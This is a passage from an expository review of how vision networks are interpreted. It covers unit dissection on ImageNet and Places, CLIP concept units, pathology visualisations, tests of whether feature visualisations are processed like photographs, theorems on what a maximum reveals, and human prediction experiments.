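A network with a low count may still have information about objects. The researchers rotated the 256 activations in conv5 of a Places network, replacing each unit with a random mixture of all of them. The number of different concepts that matched at least one unit fell by 80%, but the rotation loses no information, as with a transformer's keys and queries. The longer account reports that retraining the later layers on rotated activations gave an accuracy of 51.7%, almost the same as the 51.9% without rotation.

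Zhou, Bau and colleagues tested 12 networks trained without class labels, nearly all based on AlexNet. The training tasks included putting the pieces of a picture back in order, adding colour to black-and-white photographs and predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. The network trained to add colour had almost no colour detectors, as expected, since its input was black and white. The network trained to predict sound had some detectors for people and cars, which make characteristic noises.

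The kinds of unit a network learns evidently depend on what its task requires, although a network with few object detectors could still represent objects through combinations of units.

Three further copies of a Places AlexNet, trained from different random weights, had similar numbers of detectors, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap between ImageNet and Places. Other training choices did change the numbers. Adding batch normalisation greatly reduced the number of detectors, while accuracy rose from about 50.0% to 50.5%. Leaving out dropout, which switches off random units during training, gave more texture detectors and fewer object detectors.

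### Following one unit through a change of images

Comparing separately trained networks requires matching their units. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by continuing to train an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on Places, so they could follow each unit. Of the 256 units in conv5, 139 kept their concept. When they reversed the order, training on Places first and then ImageNet, 135 did.

One unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls, and two other dog units came to detect horses and cows, which appear in the pasture and corral scenes in Places. The old and new concepts usually had something visible in common. Of the 117 units that changed with training on Places, 47 kept a similar shape, 31 a similar texture, 18 similar colours and 13 a similar type of object. The other eight showed no clear pattern.

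A feature visualisation of the first unit might show white, flowing texture both before and after retraining. The training photographs would determine whether a reader should call this fur or water. "White, flowing texture" would be a safer description because it would be true for both networks.

However, the figure of about half needs a baseline. Units sometimes changed labels several times during retraining before settling, so some might also have changed if training had continued on ImageNet. Running that control would show how many of the 117 changes were due to the new photographs.

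### Restyled photographs

Experimenters can also alter the training photographs. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2018) reported that convolutional networks trained on ordinary photographs rely heavily on texture, and that training on restyled photographs weakens this reliance. Restyling gives a photograph the textures of another picture, such as a painting, but keeps the main outlines, so a network can still recognise a cat by the outline of its ears but not by its fur.

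According to the evidence formula, retraining on restyled images should remove texture's weight in the logits, so the visualisations should contain less fur and more ears. An accuracy test cannot confirm that the visualisations change in this way. Restyling the images leaves the network's strides and pooling unchanged, so the retrained network could ignore fur when classifying and still produce finely textured visualisations. Measuring the effect would require visualisations computed with the same settings for the ordinary network, the retrained network and an untrained copy.

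### Captions and concepts

CLIP learned from pictures and captions from the internet. Class labels are mostly nouns, but captions also describe actions, viewpoints and moods. Ghiasi and colleagues visualised CLIP's vision transformers with the method they had used for transformers trained as classifiers, and found units that seemed to respond to concepts rather than to one kind of object. Goh and colleagues (2021) had discussed related units in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*.

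For one unit in layer 10, the computed image resembled skulls beside tombstones. The ImageNet photographs that activated the unit most also included bloody weapons, zombies and skeletons, which suggested a concept such as morbidity. The image for another unit showed a disco ball, while its photographs showed loudspeakers, portable stereos, a record player and a performer. Someone who saw only the computed image would have called this unit a disco-ball detector, but the photographs suggested that the concept was music.

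A third unit shows the same problem with a simpler property, repetition. Its optimised image was a crowd of people, but its top photographs also showed many copies of other objects, so repetition seemed to matter more than people. An optimised image has to repeat something, and repeating one kind of object is enough to reach a high activation.

The labels "morbidity" and "music" are still guesses. Ghiasi and colleagues show seven of the top ten photographs for each unit, and they chose units that illustrate their point. Loudspeakers and disco balls also appear together at parties, so the "music" unit could respond to dark rooms with bright lights. Testing it on photographs of a violin in its case, sheet music, or a brightly lit party room without musical equipment would help distinguish the two explanations.

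The top photographs also depend on which collection is searched. CLIP's training pictures came from the internet, but the search for top photographs used ImageNet. A unit might have an activation of 10 for every disco ball and 8 for every loudspeaker. In a collection with 50 disco balls, its top nine photographs would all show disco balls. In a collection with three, they would show three disco balls and six loudspeakers, and the unit would appear to have a broader meaning. A collection with neither would produce nine photographs of something else, perhaps with very low activations. So researchers who compare dataset examples from two networks should search the same collection for both and report the activations. The collection should include the kinds of photographs each network was trained on, or the researchers may miss what activates one network's units most strongly.

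Ghiasi and colleagues say that transformers trained only as classifiers lack such concept units, and attribute the units to CLIP's captions. Both kinds of network can have the same design, but more than the captions changed:

| Comparison | Design | Photographs | Training goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet on ImageNet or Places | Same | Different | Name the object or name the scene |
| AlexNet with or without class labels | Nearly the same | Sometimes different | Different |
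| Vision transformer as classifier or CLIP | Can be the same | Different | Name the class or match a caption |

Internet pictures may contain more skulls, horror films and concerts than ImageNet, and a network might learn to group them without any captions. To isolate the effect of captions, one would train two copies of a transformer on the same captioned pictures, one to match the captions and the other to predict class labels. Even ImageNet and Places differ in their labels as well as their photographs, so comparing networks trained on them cannot show whether dog units develop because the training set contains many dogs or because the network is trained to distinguish breeds.

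Zhou, Bau and colleagues trained an 18-layer convolutional network (a ResNet) from scratch to help write captions for photographs of everyday scenes. Many object detectors emerged in its last convolutional layer. This suggests that training on captions can produce object detectors without class labels, but it does not settle where the concept units come from. The automatic test can only assign concepts that people have outlined in its photographs, so it could not have found a unit for morbidity.

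### Tissue under the microscope

In medicine, a reader needs expert knowledge even to recognise what a visualisation shows. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, studied UNI, a vision transformer already trained on pathology images. They kept all its weights fixed and added a final layer that computes each logit as

logit = w · f(x) + b

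Here f(x) is UNI's description of the image, and only the weights w and the constant b come from the new training. The researchers trained one such layer on nine types of tissue from colorectal cancer slides and another on 11 types of cancer. Because both use the same f, the two sets of visualisations can differ only because the logits combine UNI's existing features differently, provided the settings match. This comparison controls more than retraining a whole network would, but it doesn't show how the training images affect the features themselves.

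Four pathologists labelled real scans and images computed to maximise the logits. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the nine tissues, kappa fell from 0.75 on scans to 0.31 on the computed images. If the pathologists used all nine labels equally often, two of them would agree on about 78% of the scans and 39% of the computed images. The pathologists could still recognise fat by its large empty spaces and lymphocytes by their small, dense nuclei. They often disagreed about smooth muscle and the connective tissue around a tumour, which both contain elongated cells and stain a similar colour.

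The images for the 11 cancers were harder to tell apart. Those for cancers of the colon, rectum, lung and prostate all showed gland-like structures. Glands help distinguish colon cancer from melanoma but not from prostate cancer, so they can have a high weight in several logits. The classifier was right for 86% of the images in this task. Much of what it uses to separate similar cancers is therefore either missing from the computed images or present in a form that pathologists do not recognise.

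Gustav and colleagues also made activation atlases. They grouped real image patches by their activations in a middle layer, averaged the activations in each group and computed an image that reproduces each average. Agreement on the nine tissues was higher for these images, with a kappa of 0.58. One likely reason is that an average of real activations stays closer to ordinary tissue than an image optimised to maximise a logit.

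For the cancers, agreement on the atlases fell as the categories became finer, from 0.82 for a few broad groups to 0.11 for all 11 types. The researchers attribute this to real similarity between the cancers, since pathologists also agreed less on real scans. Similarity between the cancers explains differences between the tasks, but not why the same pathologists agreed less on computed images than on scans of the same nine tissues. At least that part of the ambiguity comes from the visualisations or UNI's features.

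The tissue patches had gone through colour normalisation, which evens out differences in staining, but the cancer patches had not. A difference in pink or purple between the two sets of visualisations could therefore come from this step rather than from the disease. The researchers also computed the visualisations from only one trained version of each final layer, so the study does not show how much they would vary between training runs.

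Gustav and colleagues advise treating such images as specific to the model and dataset, not as faithful pictures of how the model reaches a decision. A pathologist who finds a gland pattern in the image for colon cancer can take it as a hypothesis about this classifier and these 11 classes. Adding or removing a class could change how the final layer weights the same features, even with UNI unchanged.

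## Whether visualisations are processed like natural images: a test on Inception-V1

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested the assumption that Inception-V1 processes visualisations much like ordinary photographs. A pathologist who sees a gland in the computed image for colon cancer probably makes a similar assumption about that image and slides with glands. The researchers computed visualisations of the network's logits, fed them back in and compared the activations in each layer with those produced by photographs of the same class. Through about the first two thirds of the layers, a visualisation's activations were no more similar to those of photographs of its own class than those of photographs of different classes were to each other.

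### The layer-by-layer comparison

They used logits because it is clear what a logit should respond to, which is rarely true of a unit in a hidden layer. The test had four steps:

1. Pick 10 of the 1,000 classes at random and compute 10 visualisations of each class's logit with the standard frequency-space method.
2. Run these images and ImageNet validation photographs through the network, leaving out photographs that it misclassifies, and record the activations at 138 layers and sub-layers.
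3. At each layer, correlate the activations for three kinds of pair: a visualisation and a photograph of its class, two photographs of one class, and two photographs of different classes.
4. Average the correlations for each kind of pair and put the first average on a scale set by the other two.

They calculated only a sample of the possible correlations, since the full comparison would have taken about 1,800 years.

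The measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations and ignores their size. Suppose four neurons have activations of 0, 1, 2 and 10 for one image and 0, 3, 4 and 5 for another. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1, while the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is 0.74. Exciting the right neurons unusually strongly therefore does not lower a visualisation's score. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity led to the same conclusion.

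The rescaled score for a layer is

score = (V − D) / (S − D)

where V is the average correlation between visualisations and photographs of their class, S the average for photographs of the same class and D the average for photographs of different classes. If S is 0.40, D is 0.30 and V is 0.31, the score is 0.1. A score of 1 would mean that visualisations resemble photographs of their class as closely as those photographs resemble each other.

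The score stayed near 0 until about two thirds of the way through the network, then rose. Low scores in the first layers are not a serious problem, because a visualisation can reasonably have different edges and colours from a photograph. The score is unreliable where S and D are close together. If S is 0.32 and D is 0.30, a change of 0.01 in V changes the score by 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers where the gap was below 0.01 and smoothed the curve over seven neighbouring layers.

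The low scores in the middle layers matter more because these layers are supposed to respond to textures and parts of objects, the features people usually describe when they interpret a visualisation. If a "cat" visualisation shows paws and a middle layer has a unit for paws, both the visualisation and photographs of cats should activate that unit.

The rise in the last third is weaker evidence that visualisations and photographs are alike, because the optimisation raises the class's logit and can only do so by changing the activations that feed into it. Two images can also produce similar late activations through different units in earlier layers.

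### What a low or high score can establish

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. Their result is good evidence that, for the method and logits they tested, a visualisation and a photograph can produce the same classification through largely different processing. It does not show which parts of the visualisation are misleading.

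Some of the mismatch may come from layout. The comparison covers every neuron, including 802,816 in the largest layer, which has 64 channels of 112 by 112 positions. A paw at the top left of one image and a paw at the bottom right of another excite different neurons in the same channel. ImageNet photographs often have one object near the centre, while visualisations tend to scatter fragments across the whole image. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would show how much of the mismatch remains when layout is ignored.

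Backgrounds could have a similar effect. Photographs of one class often share a setting, which raises S. If a logit responded only to a bird, an accurate visualisation might leave out the branches and sky, which would lower its score. So a low score is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove a particular interpretation wrong.

A reviewer suggested that visualisations might fail simply because they are unlike the training images. Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the two reference values, S and D, with two sets of less familiar photographs. The first was from ImageNet-V2, a newer collection with the same classes as ImageNet, on which standard networks are roughly 10 to 15% less accurate. The second was from NINCO, whose photographs show objects outside ImageNet's classes. If unfamiliarity were enough to disrupt the activations, two photographs of the same unfamiliar class should also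 have produced dissimilar activations. Their activations were still much more similar than those of visualisations and ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers.

This rules out a mild shift in the kind of image as the explanation, but not a severe one, because NINCO's images are photographs with ordinary lighting and amounts of fine detail. A computed image may be much further from any training image.

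Geirhos and colleagues consider passing the test necessary but not sufficient for a visualisation to be trustworthy. They think it is necessary because a picture meant to explain how the network handles photographs should excite roughly the same units that photographs do. To explain why it is not sufficient, they imagine training photographs in which every cow stands on grass, and a unit that responds only to the grass. A visualisation with a realistic cow on grass would activate the network much as the photographs do and pass the test, yet a viewer would probably conclude that the unit detects cows.

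Photographs that strongly excite a unit pass automatically, since the network processes them like other photographs. But they would contain the same cows.

The experiment tested one visualisation method on final-layer units of one network. Units in hidden layers might do better or worse, and Geirhos and colleagues say that results could differ for other networks.

### Later tests with other methods and networks

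*Feature Accentuation* (2024) applied the same kind of comparison to another method, again on Inception-V1. The method starts from a photograph instead of noise and searches for

x* = argmax [a(x) − λ × |h(x) − h(x₀)|]

Here x₀ is the original photograph and h(x) is the list of activations in an early layer. The penalty grows as these activations move away from those of the original photograph, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The experiment used 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 random classes and changed each one over 100 steps to increase the logit of its class.

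Conventional visualisations again correlated poorly with photographs of their class through most of the network. The altered photographs correlated more strongly with other photographs of the class than those photographs did with each other. The calculation left out each altered photograph's correlation with its own original, which would have been trivially high.

A visualisation can match a class's photographs more closely than they match each other, because optimisation can exaggerate what is typical of the class. Suppose the activations for each photograph are the sum of a part common to the class and an equally large part specific to that photograph. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.50. If the optimisation doubles the common part in one of them, the correlation rises to 2/√10 = 0.63.

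Much of the success comes from the penalty, which worked best at an intermediate value of λ. With λ set to zero, the images came to behave more like conventional visualisations, even though they had started as photographs. With λ very high, they matched photographs well in early layers but less well in late ones.

These images can still mislead. Raising the "school bus" logit for a photograph of an iguana changed the picture substantially, although the original photograph had strongly lowered that logit. A viewer might think the network had seen something like a bus in the iguana. The paper suggests hiding changes in regions that contributed little to the original response.

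Simpler tests on other networks provide related evidence. Görgün and colleagues compared activations for visualisations and photographs of five dog breeds in ResNet-50's last layer before the logits, using a two-dimensional map that places images with similar activations close together. The photographs formed five separate clusters. The frequency-space images for all five breeds collapsed to a single point away from every cluster, while VITAL's images were near the centres of the correct clusters. DeepInversion's images also fell in the correct clusters, although people could hardly recognise a dog in them, so similar activations in a late layer do not guarantee that people can understand an image. Such maps distort distances, so the collapse is stronger evidence of a problem than the exact positions are.

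They also checked whether each network gave a class visualisation the intended label:

| Network | Frequency space | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 60% | 66% | 99.97% |
| DenseNet121 | 16% | 9% | 99.93% |
| ViT-L-16 | 25% | 44% | 99.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 17% | 25% | 89.6% |

ConvNeXt and DenseNet121 are convolutional networks, and the other two are vision transformers. Low values here are surprising, because the first two methods raise the logit of the intended class. One MACO image for "Maltese dog" scored highest as a silky terrier, with "coral reef" second. Low values may be partly due to both methods optimising random crops, while the networks classified the whole picture.

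These tests examine only the end of each network. A visualisation could get the right label and still have unusual activations in the middle layers, as happened in Inception-V1. Applying the full comparison to VGG-16 or a transformer would test whether this also happens there.

### What a maximum leaves open

A visualisation shows where a unit's activation is highest, which does not determine the unit's activation on other inputs. This would be true even if the visualisation activated the network exactly as photographs do.

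If x measures how closely an image resembles a dog, from 0 to 1, two units could have activations x and x¹⁰. Both have their minimum, 0, at x = 0 and their maximum, 1, at x = 1, so perfect visualisations of their lowest and highest points would look the same. But an image with x = 0.8 would give the first unit an activation of 0.8 and the second only 0.107, because the second responds strongly only to an almost perfect dog.

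Geirhos and colleagues state this observation formally as theorems. They scale pixel values and activations to lie between 0 and 1. An observer receives the images that produce the highest and lowest activation, along with both activations, and may use any rule to predict the activation for other images. The observer can always keep the error to at most half the distance between the minimum and maximum by guessing their midpoint.

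The first theorem shows that, for many classes of function, no rule for predicting activations from a function's extremes can guarantee an error of less than half the range. For any function in such a class, there is another with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least that much on some image. The second theorem gives a similar result for the easier task of predicting whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

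The proof uses pairs of functions that agree at their extremes and differ sharply between them. For example, x¹⁰ and its mirror image x^(1/10) equal 0.001 and 0.93 at x = 0.5, so any single prediction at that point must be wrong by at least about 0.47 for one of them. Higher powers bring this minimum error as close to 0.5 as we like. The published proof uses functions made of straight segments, which a network with ReLUs can reproduce exactly.

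What an observer can predict depends on what else they know about the function:

| Known about the function | Is an accurate prediction guaranteed? | Is it guaranteed whether the value is nearer the maximum or minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (never bulges above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No |
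| Its slope has a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It is linear, with two or more inputs | No | No |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

For convex functions, the lower bound on the worst error falls from half the range to a quarter, which still prevents accurate prediction. A limit on the slope helps when it leaves the function little freedom. If a function must rise from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1 and its slope cannot exceed 1, it has to be a straight line. If the slope can reach 2, the function can stay flat for the first half and climb in the second, or climb first and then stay flat.

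This is a possible reason to trust visualisations of adversarially trained networks more, because robust networks tend to have a lower limit on the slope. However, the limit may never be low enough in a real network for the guarantee to apply.

The result for linear functions may seem to contradict AlexNet's first layer, where the best image is a copy of the filter. The difference comes from how each case limits the pixels. Take two units with activations

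(3x₁ − x₂ + 1)/4 and (x₁ − 3x₂ + 3)/4

where each pixel can have any value from 0 to 1. Both units reach their maximum of 1 at the image (1, 0) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 1). At (1, 1), the first has an activation of 0.75 and the second 0.25. The best image reveals only the sign of each weight, because every pixel goes to one end of its range.

If the optimisation instead limits the image's overall size, as in the AlexNet example, the best image is proportional to the weights, so the two units give different pictures. Geirhos and colleagues note that a penalty during optimisation can restore the missing information in this way.

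Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a network can alter it to produce different visualisations while its behaviour on natural images hardly changes.

Top dataset examples don't remove the difficulty, because two functions can agree on their five or ten highest points and still differ nearby. The sampling method of Zhou and colleagues provides some of the missing information by showing images with a range of activations. A finite set of samples doesn't determine the function's other values, but it could distinguish the x unit from the x¹⁰ unit.

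### Trained networks and typical images

These theorems describe the worst case. They cover any function in a class, including ones that training would never produce, and they measure the largest error over all possible images, including television static. A rule could fail badly on static and still predict a trained unit's response to photographs quite well.

Geirhos and colleagues answer that their counterexamples are simple functions, so there is no obvious reason for training to avoid them. They acknowledge that nobody knows how often training produces them. People can predict some units' responses from visualisations better than chance, which does not contradict the theorems. Their guesses may work for the units tested, but the theorems provide no way to tell in advance which units they will work for.

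Evidence from a trained ResNet-50 suggests that the missing information matters in practice. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off each channel in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on every ImageNet validation photograph. They then calculated what share of the channel's total effect came from the photographs that activated it most:

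| Photographs included | First layer | Last group of blocks | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% (100 photographs) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The top 100 photographs together account for only 1.5% of the effect across the network, though that is nearly eight times the share of 100 average photographs. The total adds up helpful and harmful effects without cancelling them out, so many tiny, perhaps accidental changes may make the effect look more widely spread than it would under a stricter measure.

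Photographs that activated a channel less strongly often had different content from those that activated it most. One channel in the last group of blocks responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dog-like animals. Its strongest responses alone would reveal only the snow and skiing. Another channel responded to birds at every activation level, though the kind of bird varied with the level, so a bird in its visualisation would be a reasonable guide to the rest of its behaviour. Trained networks therefore contain both kinds of unit, and a reader can't tell which kind they are looking at from the visualisation alone.

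If extra knowledge about a function makes prediction easier, simpler units should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units in Inception-V1. They started activation maximisation from 20 strongly activating photographs per unit and measured how much the gradient changed direction from step to step. The gradient of a perfectly linear unit would not change direction at all. Units whose gradient turned less in the first steps were somewhat easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36. A second measure, how far the whole path departed from a straight line, had almost no relation to interpretability (0.02). They regard the result as preliminary, which is justified because the two measures disagree.

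### An image more face-like than a face

The images that maximise a response can also lie outside the range that photographs cover. Bladon and Bent (2026) give an example in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*. They studied a network that uses the activations of V-JEPA 2, a transformer trained on video, to predict brain-scan responses at about 20,000 points on the surface of the cortex. They optimised still images to raise the predicted response of one brain region while lowering the average response elsewhere, using 3,000 steps from each of five random starts.

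The images for the fusiform face area, a region that responds especially to faces, contained eyes, noses and mouths. The predicted responses of this region were:

| Image | Predicted response |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimised image | 0.339 |

The optimised image drove the predicted region about four times as strongly as the photograph, measured from a zero point that is roughly the region's average response. The ratio is 3.6 when measured from the response to noise. Bladon and Bent used only one photograph and one drawing, so the best of several thousand portraits might well have come closer to the optimised image's response.

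The choice of comparison can even reverse the result. Görgün and colleagues compared visualisations of 90 inner neurons in ResNet-50 with the 50 ImageNet photographs that activated each neuron most. A frequency-space image activated its neuron more than a random photograph from that neuron's 50 only about 31% of the time. Images computed to maximise activation therefore do not always exceed the strongest photographs, though different settings might change the result for the same neurons.

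In the brain model, the clearest face was not the image with the highest predicted response. Optimising in colour raised the response only from 0.339 to 0.343, but added fine texture over the face. Bladon and Bent recommend choosing representative images by looking at several runs instead of taking the one with the highest activation. This gives more legible images, but it also lets the viewer's expectations influence the choice. In their own overview, they replaced one of the five face images with the clearest face the procedure had produced.

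The fourfold difference is a property of the model, since no one's brain was scanned with these images. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) describes earlier work in which images optimised on a similar kind of model drove recorded responses in a visual area of macaque monkeys. That makes a real effect plausible, but its size in the human face area would have to be measured.

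### Exploring and confirming

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm claims about it. A visualisation full of fur can suggest that a unit responds to fur. A researcher can then test this by recording the unit's activation on photographs of furry and smooth animals, on fur coats and carpets, and on images that excite it only moderately. A second visualisation that also contains fur would be a poor test, because it would probably excite the network in the same unusual way as the first.

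They also advise combining visualisations with other methods, including dataset examples, and running the layer-by-layer comparison on any new visualisation method. A method such as VITAL, which directly matches the activations of reference photographs, would score high in the matched layers by design. Testing it on layers it did not match, and against photographs it did not use as references, would be fairer.

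## Whether people can predict a network's behaviour from its visualisations

If a feature visualisation gives a good idea of what a unit detects, someone who has seen it should be able to predict how the unit responds to new photographs. Researchers have tested this by showing people a unit's visualisations and asking which of two images excites the unit more. People sometimes guess correctly without any help, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as a difference:

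usefulness = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

By this measure, feature visualisations of Inception-V1 were worth about 30 percentage points in one test and 7 in another.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first test of this kind on a network's intermediate layers. They visualised channels of Inception-V1 with the standard frequency-space method. Participants saw nine images that strongly excite a channel on one side of the screen and nine that give it very low activations on the other. Two new ImageNet photographs appeared between them, one from each end of the channel's activation range. Participants had to pick the one that excites the channel more, so guessing would be right 50% of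 the time.

In the first experiment, ten people answered correctly 82% of the time on average with feature visualisations, 92% with dataset examples (real photographs) and close to 50% with neither. Their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster, and more confident, with dataset examples than with feature visualisations. Feature visualisations therefore contain useful information about a channel, but dataset examples contained more in this test.

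One objection is that dataset examples have an unfair advantage, because the photographs in the question also activate the unit strongly. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how units behave on natural images. That justifies testing people on photographs, but they can still match photographs of birds on branches without knowing whether the channel responds to the birds or the branches.

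A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of images. With one strongly activating image, accuracy was 64% for feature visualisations and 73% for dataset examples. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, it was 72% and 91%. This last condition repeated the first experiment. Accuracy for dataset examples hardly changed, but accuracy for feature visualisations fell from 82% to 72%, so the 82% figure is not very reliable.

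People who knew about convolutional networks predicted no more accurately than those who did not. Accuracy was only slightly higher for channels chosen for their legible visualisations than for random ones, and the difference was not significant. Accuracy was fairly high in most layers, from those with stripes and colours to those with parts of objects, but in most layers people predicted more accurately from dataset examples than from visualisations.

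### Predicting the effect of a hidden patch

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can tell which part of a photograph excites a unit, which is harder than telling which photograph does. The study again used Inception-V1. In the test, which Fel and colleagues later adapted for MACO, people chose between two copies of a photograph, each partly covered by a square of 90 by 90 pixels. The researchers placed one square where it lowered the channel's activation most and the other where it left the activation highest.

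The study involved 323 crowd workers and channels from nine layers. Accuracy was 67% with feature visualisations and 60% with no images. It was between 66% and 67% with dataset examples, with a mixture of dataset examples and feature visualisations, and with dataset examples blurred except for the most important patch. Optimised images are supposed to isolate what causes a response, so they should have had an advantage over photographs in this test.

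Simple rules that use no knowledge of the channel did nearly as well as the visualisations. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered scored 63%, and so did always choosing the copy whose square hides the less varied part of the image. People using the visualisations scored only about four points higher. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain this small gain, because two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers.

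The task may also be hard for reasons unrelated to the visualisations. A square of fixed size may cover only part of what matters, or cover something irrelevant as well. Even the blurred photographs, which showed the important patch directly, did not raise accuracy. People tended to do better when the two copies' activations differed more, and results varied widely between channels. They did well on one channel that apparently responds to yellow and black, and worse than chance on another.

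MACO's images did help in the later MACO study, which used logits instead of channels. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which also describes that study, cautions against running such tests on individual neurons, since a neuron may not correspond to a single feature.

### The same test on nine networks

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the two-photograph test to nine networks, with 767 randomly chosen units and more than 1,900 crowd workers. The networks ranged in size from Inception-V1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. They included ordinary, wider, adversarially trained and CLIP-trained versions of ResNet-50.

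Earlier researchers had tuned the optimisation settings for Inception-V1, but the best number of steps and the best weight on variety between images differed between networks, and sometimes between two units in one layer. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore ran each optimisation for at least 2,500 steps and stopped when the gradient was no longer shrinking. For each unit, they looked for the largest weight on variety that still gave images activating the unit at least as strongly as the most activating photograph. This makes the images comparable in how well they activate their units, though not necessarily in how easy they are to understand.

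They tested the vision transformers only with dataset examples, so the comparison has no human score for feature visualisations of transformers. Ghiasi and colleagues' method gave intelligible images only with large amounts of added noise, which in their view turns the optimisation into something like a random search.

With dataset examples, people scored about 80% on every network, and most differences between networks were not significant. Before the study, the researchers had decided that a gap of 10 points would matter in practice. No network was easier to understand than Inception-V1, the oldest of them, and the newer ConvNeXt and vision transformer were harder. Training on 400 million captioned pictures instead of about a million ImageNet photographs did not make networks easier to understand overall.

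Feature visualisations were less helpful than dataset examples for every network on which the researchers tested both. They also tended to be less helpful for networks that classify ImageNet more accurately. The clearest improvement came from adversarial training. With feature visualisations, people did significantly better on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than on any other network except Inception-V1. The ordinary ResNet-50 has the same design, so this result supports Engstrom and colleagues' judgement that adversarial training makes the images more recognisable. It also shows that the gain has some practical value, although dataset examples were much more useful even for this network.

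A layer's depth was a poor predictor of how well people did on its units, except in the two CLIP-trained networks, where units in later layers were clearly easier. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets makes later layers easier to interpret and earlier ones harder, but the captions used in CLIP training could be responsible instead.

### What people can guess by elimination

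Small differences in accuracy between networks mean little if people can guess correctly more often on one network than on another. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) checked this for two of the nine networks. They kept the weakly activating examples but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of each unit's activation range, which reveal almost nothing about what activates it. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (46 participants).

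People can evidently reach the right answer by elimination. If the weak examples all show corn and so does one of the two photographs, the other must be correct, whatever it contains.

In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, which leaves about 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26 for the transformer and so reverses the ranking. However, the reversal depends on using subtraction. ResNet-50's baseline was 60%, so the maximum gain was 40 points, and it achieved 23 of them, or 58%. The transformer achieved 26.4 of a possible 46.4 points, or 57%. The safest conclusion is that this test does not show which of the two is easier to understand.

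### Less extreme photographs

The standard test is also easy because it compares photographs from opposite ends of a unit's range. In the 2023 study, the strong photograph in each question was one of the 200, out of about 1.28 million, that excite the unit most. Someone could do well without knowing how the unit responds to photographs between the extremes, as one would expect from Geirhos and colleagues' theorems.

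Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on ResNet-50 and its CLIP-trained version with less extreme photographs. At the first level of difficulty, the strong photograph came from the 99th percentile, so about 12,800 photographs in the collection would excite the unit more. That is still a strong response, but accuracy dropped sharply with dataset examples and fell close to 50% with feature visualisations. The researchers tried the 95th and 85th percentiles only with dataset examples, and accuracy fell further. Units that people understood well in the easy test were not reliably easy to understand in the harder ones.

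Some decline is expected because the two photographs in a question also become more similar in activation. The harder test might also be unfair if a unit had a separate cluster of very high activations, since the examples could then illustrate one kind of behaviour and the questions another. The researchers found no such cluster, because the distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly.

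A smooth distribution does not guarantee that a channel responds to the same content at every activation level, though. Oikarinen and Weng's snow-and-skiing channel also responds, less strongly, to dog-like animals, and its activations could still taper off smoothly. For such a channel, the harder questions would be unfair to participants who had seen only snow, but they would also correctly show that snow poorly describes the channel's ordinary behaviour. Under either explanation, success on the most extreme photographs is weak evidence that a reading applies to typical ones.

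Testing whether people can predict the whole range of activations, rather than just choose between extremes, takes more of their time. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 participants saw five strong examples for a feature and then rated the expected activation in each of 16 parts of ten new images as low, medium or high. Half of those images were strong examples and half were random. Participants took 25 minutes on average for just two features.

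### An automated score for 835 networks

Human tests are also too expensive for comparing many designs. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgements of how similar two images look. Let q⁺ and q⁻ be the strongly and weakly activating photographs in a question, E⁺ and E⁻ the two sets of examples, and s the average similarity between a photograph and a set. The probability of a correct answer is

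p = σ(α × {[s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]})

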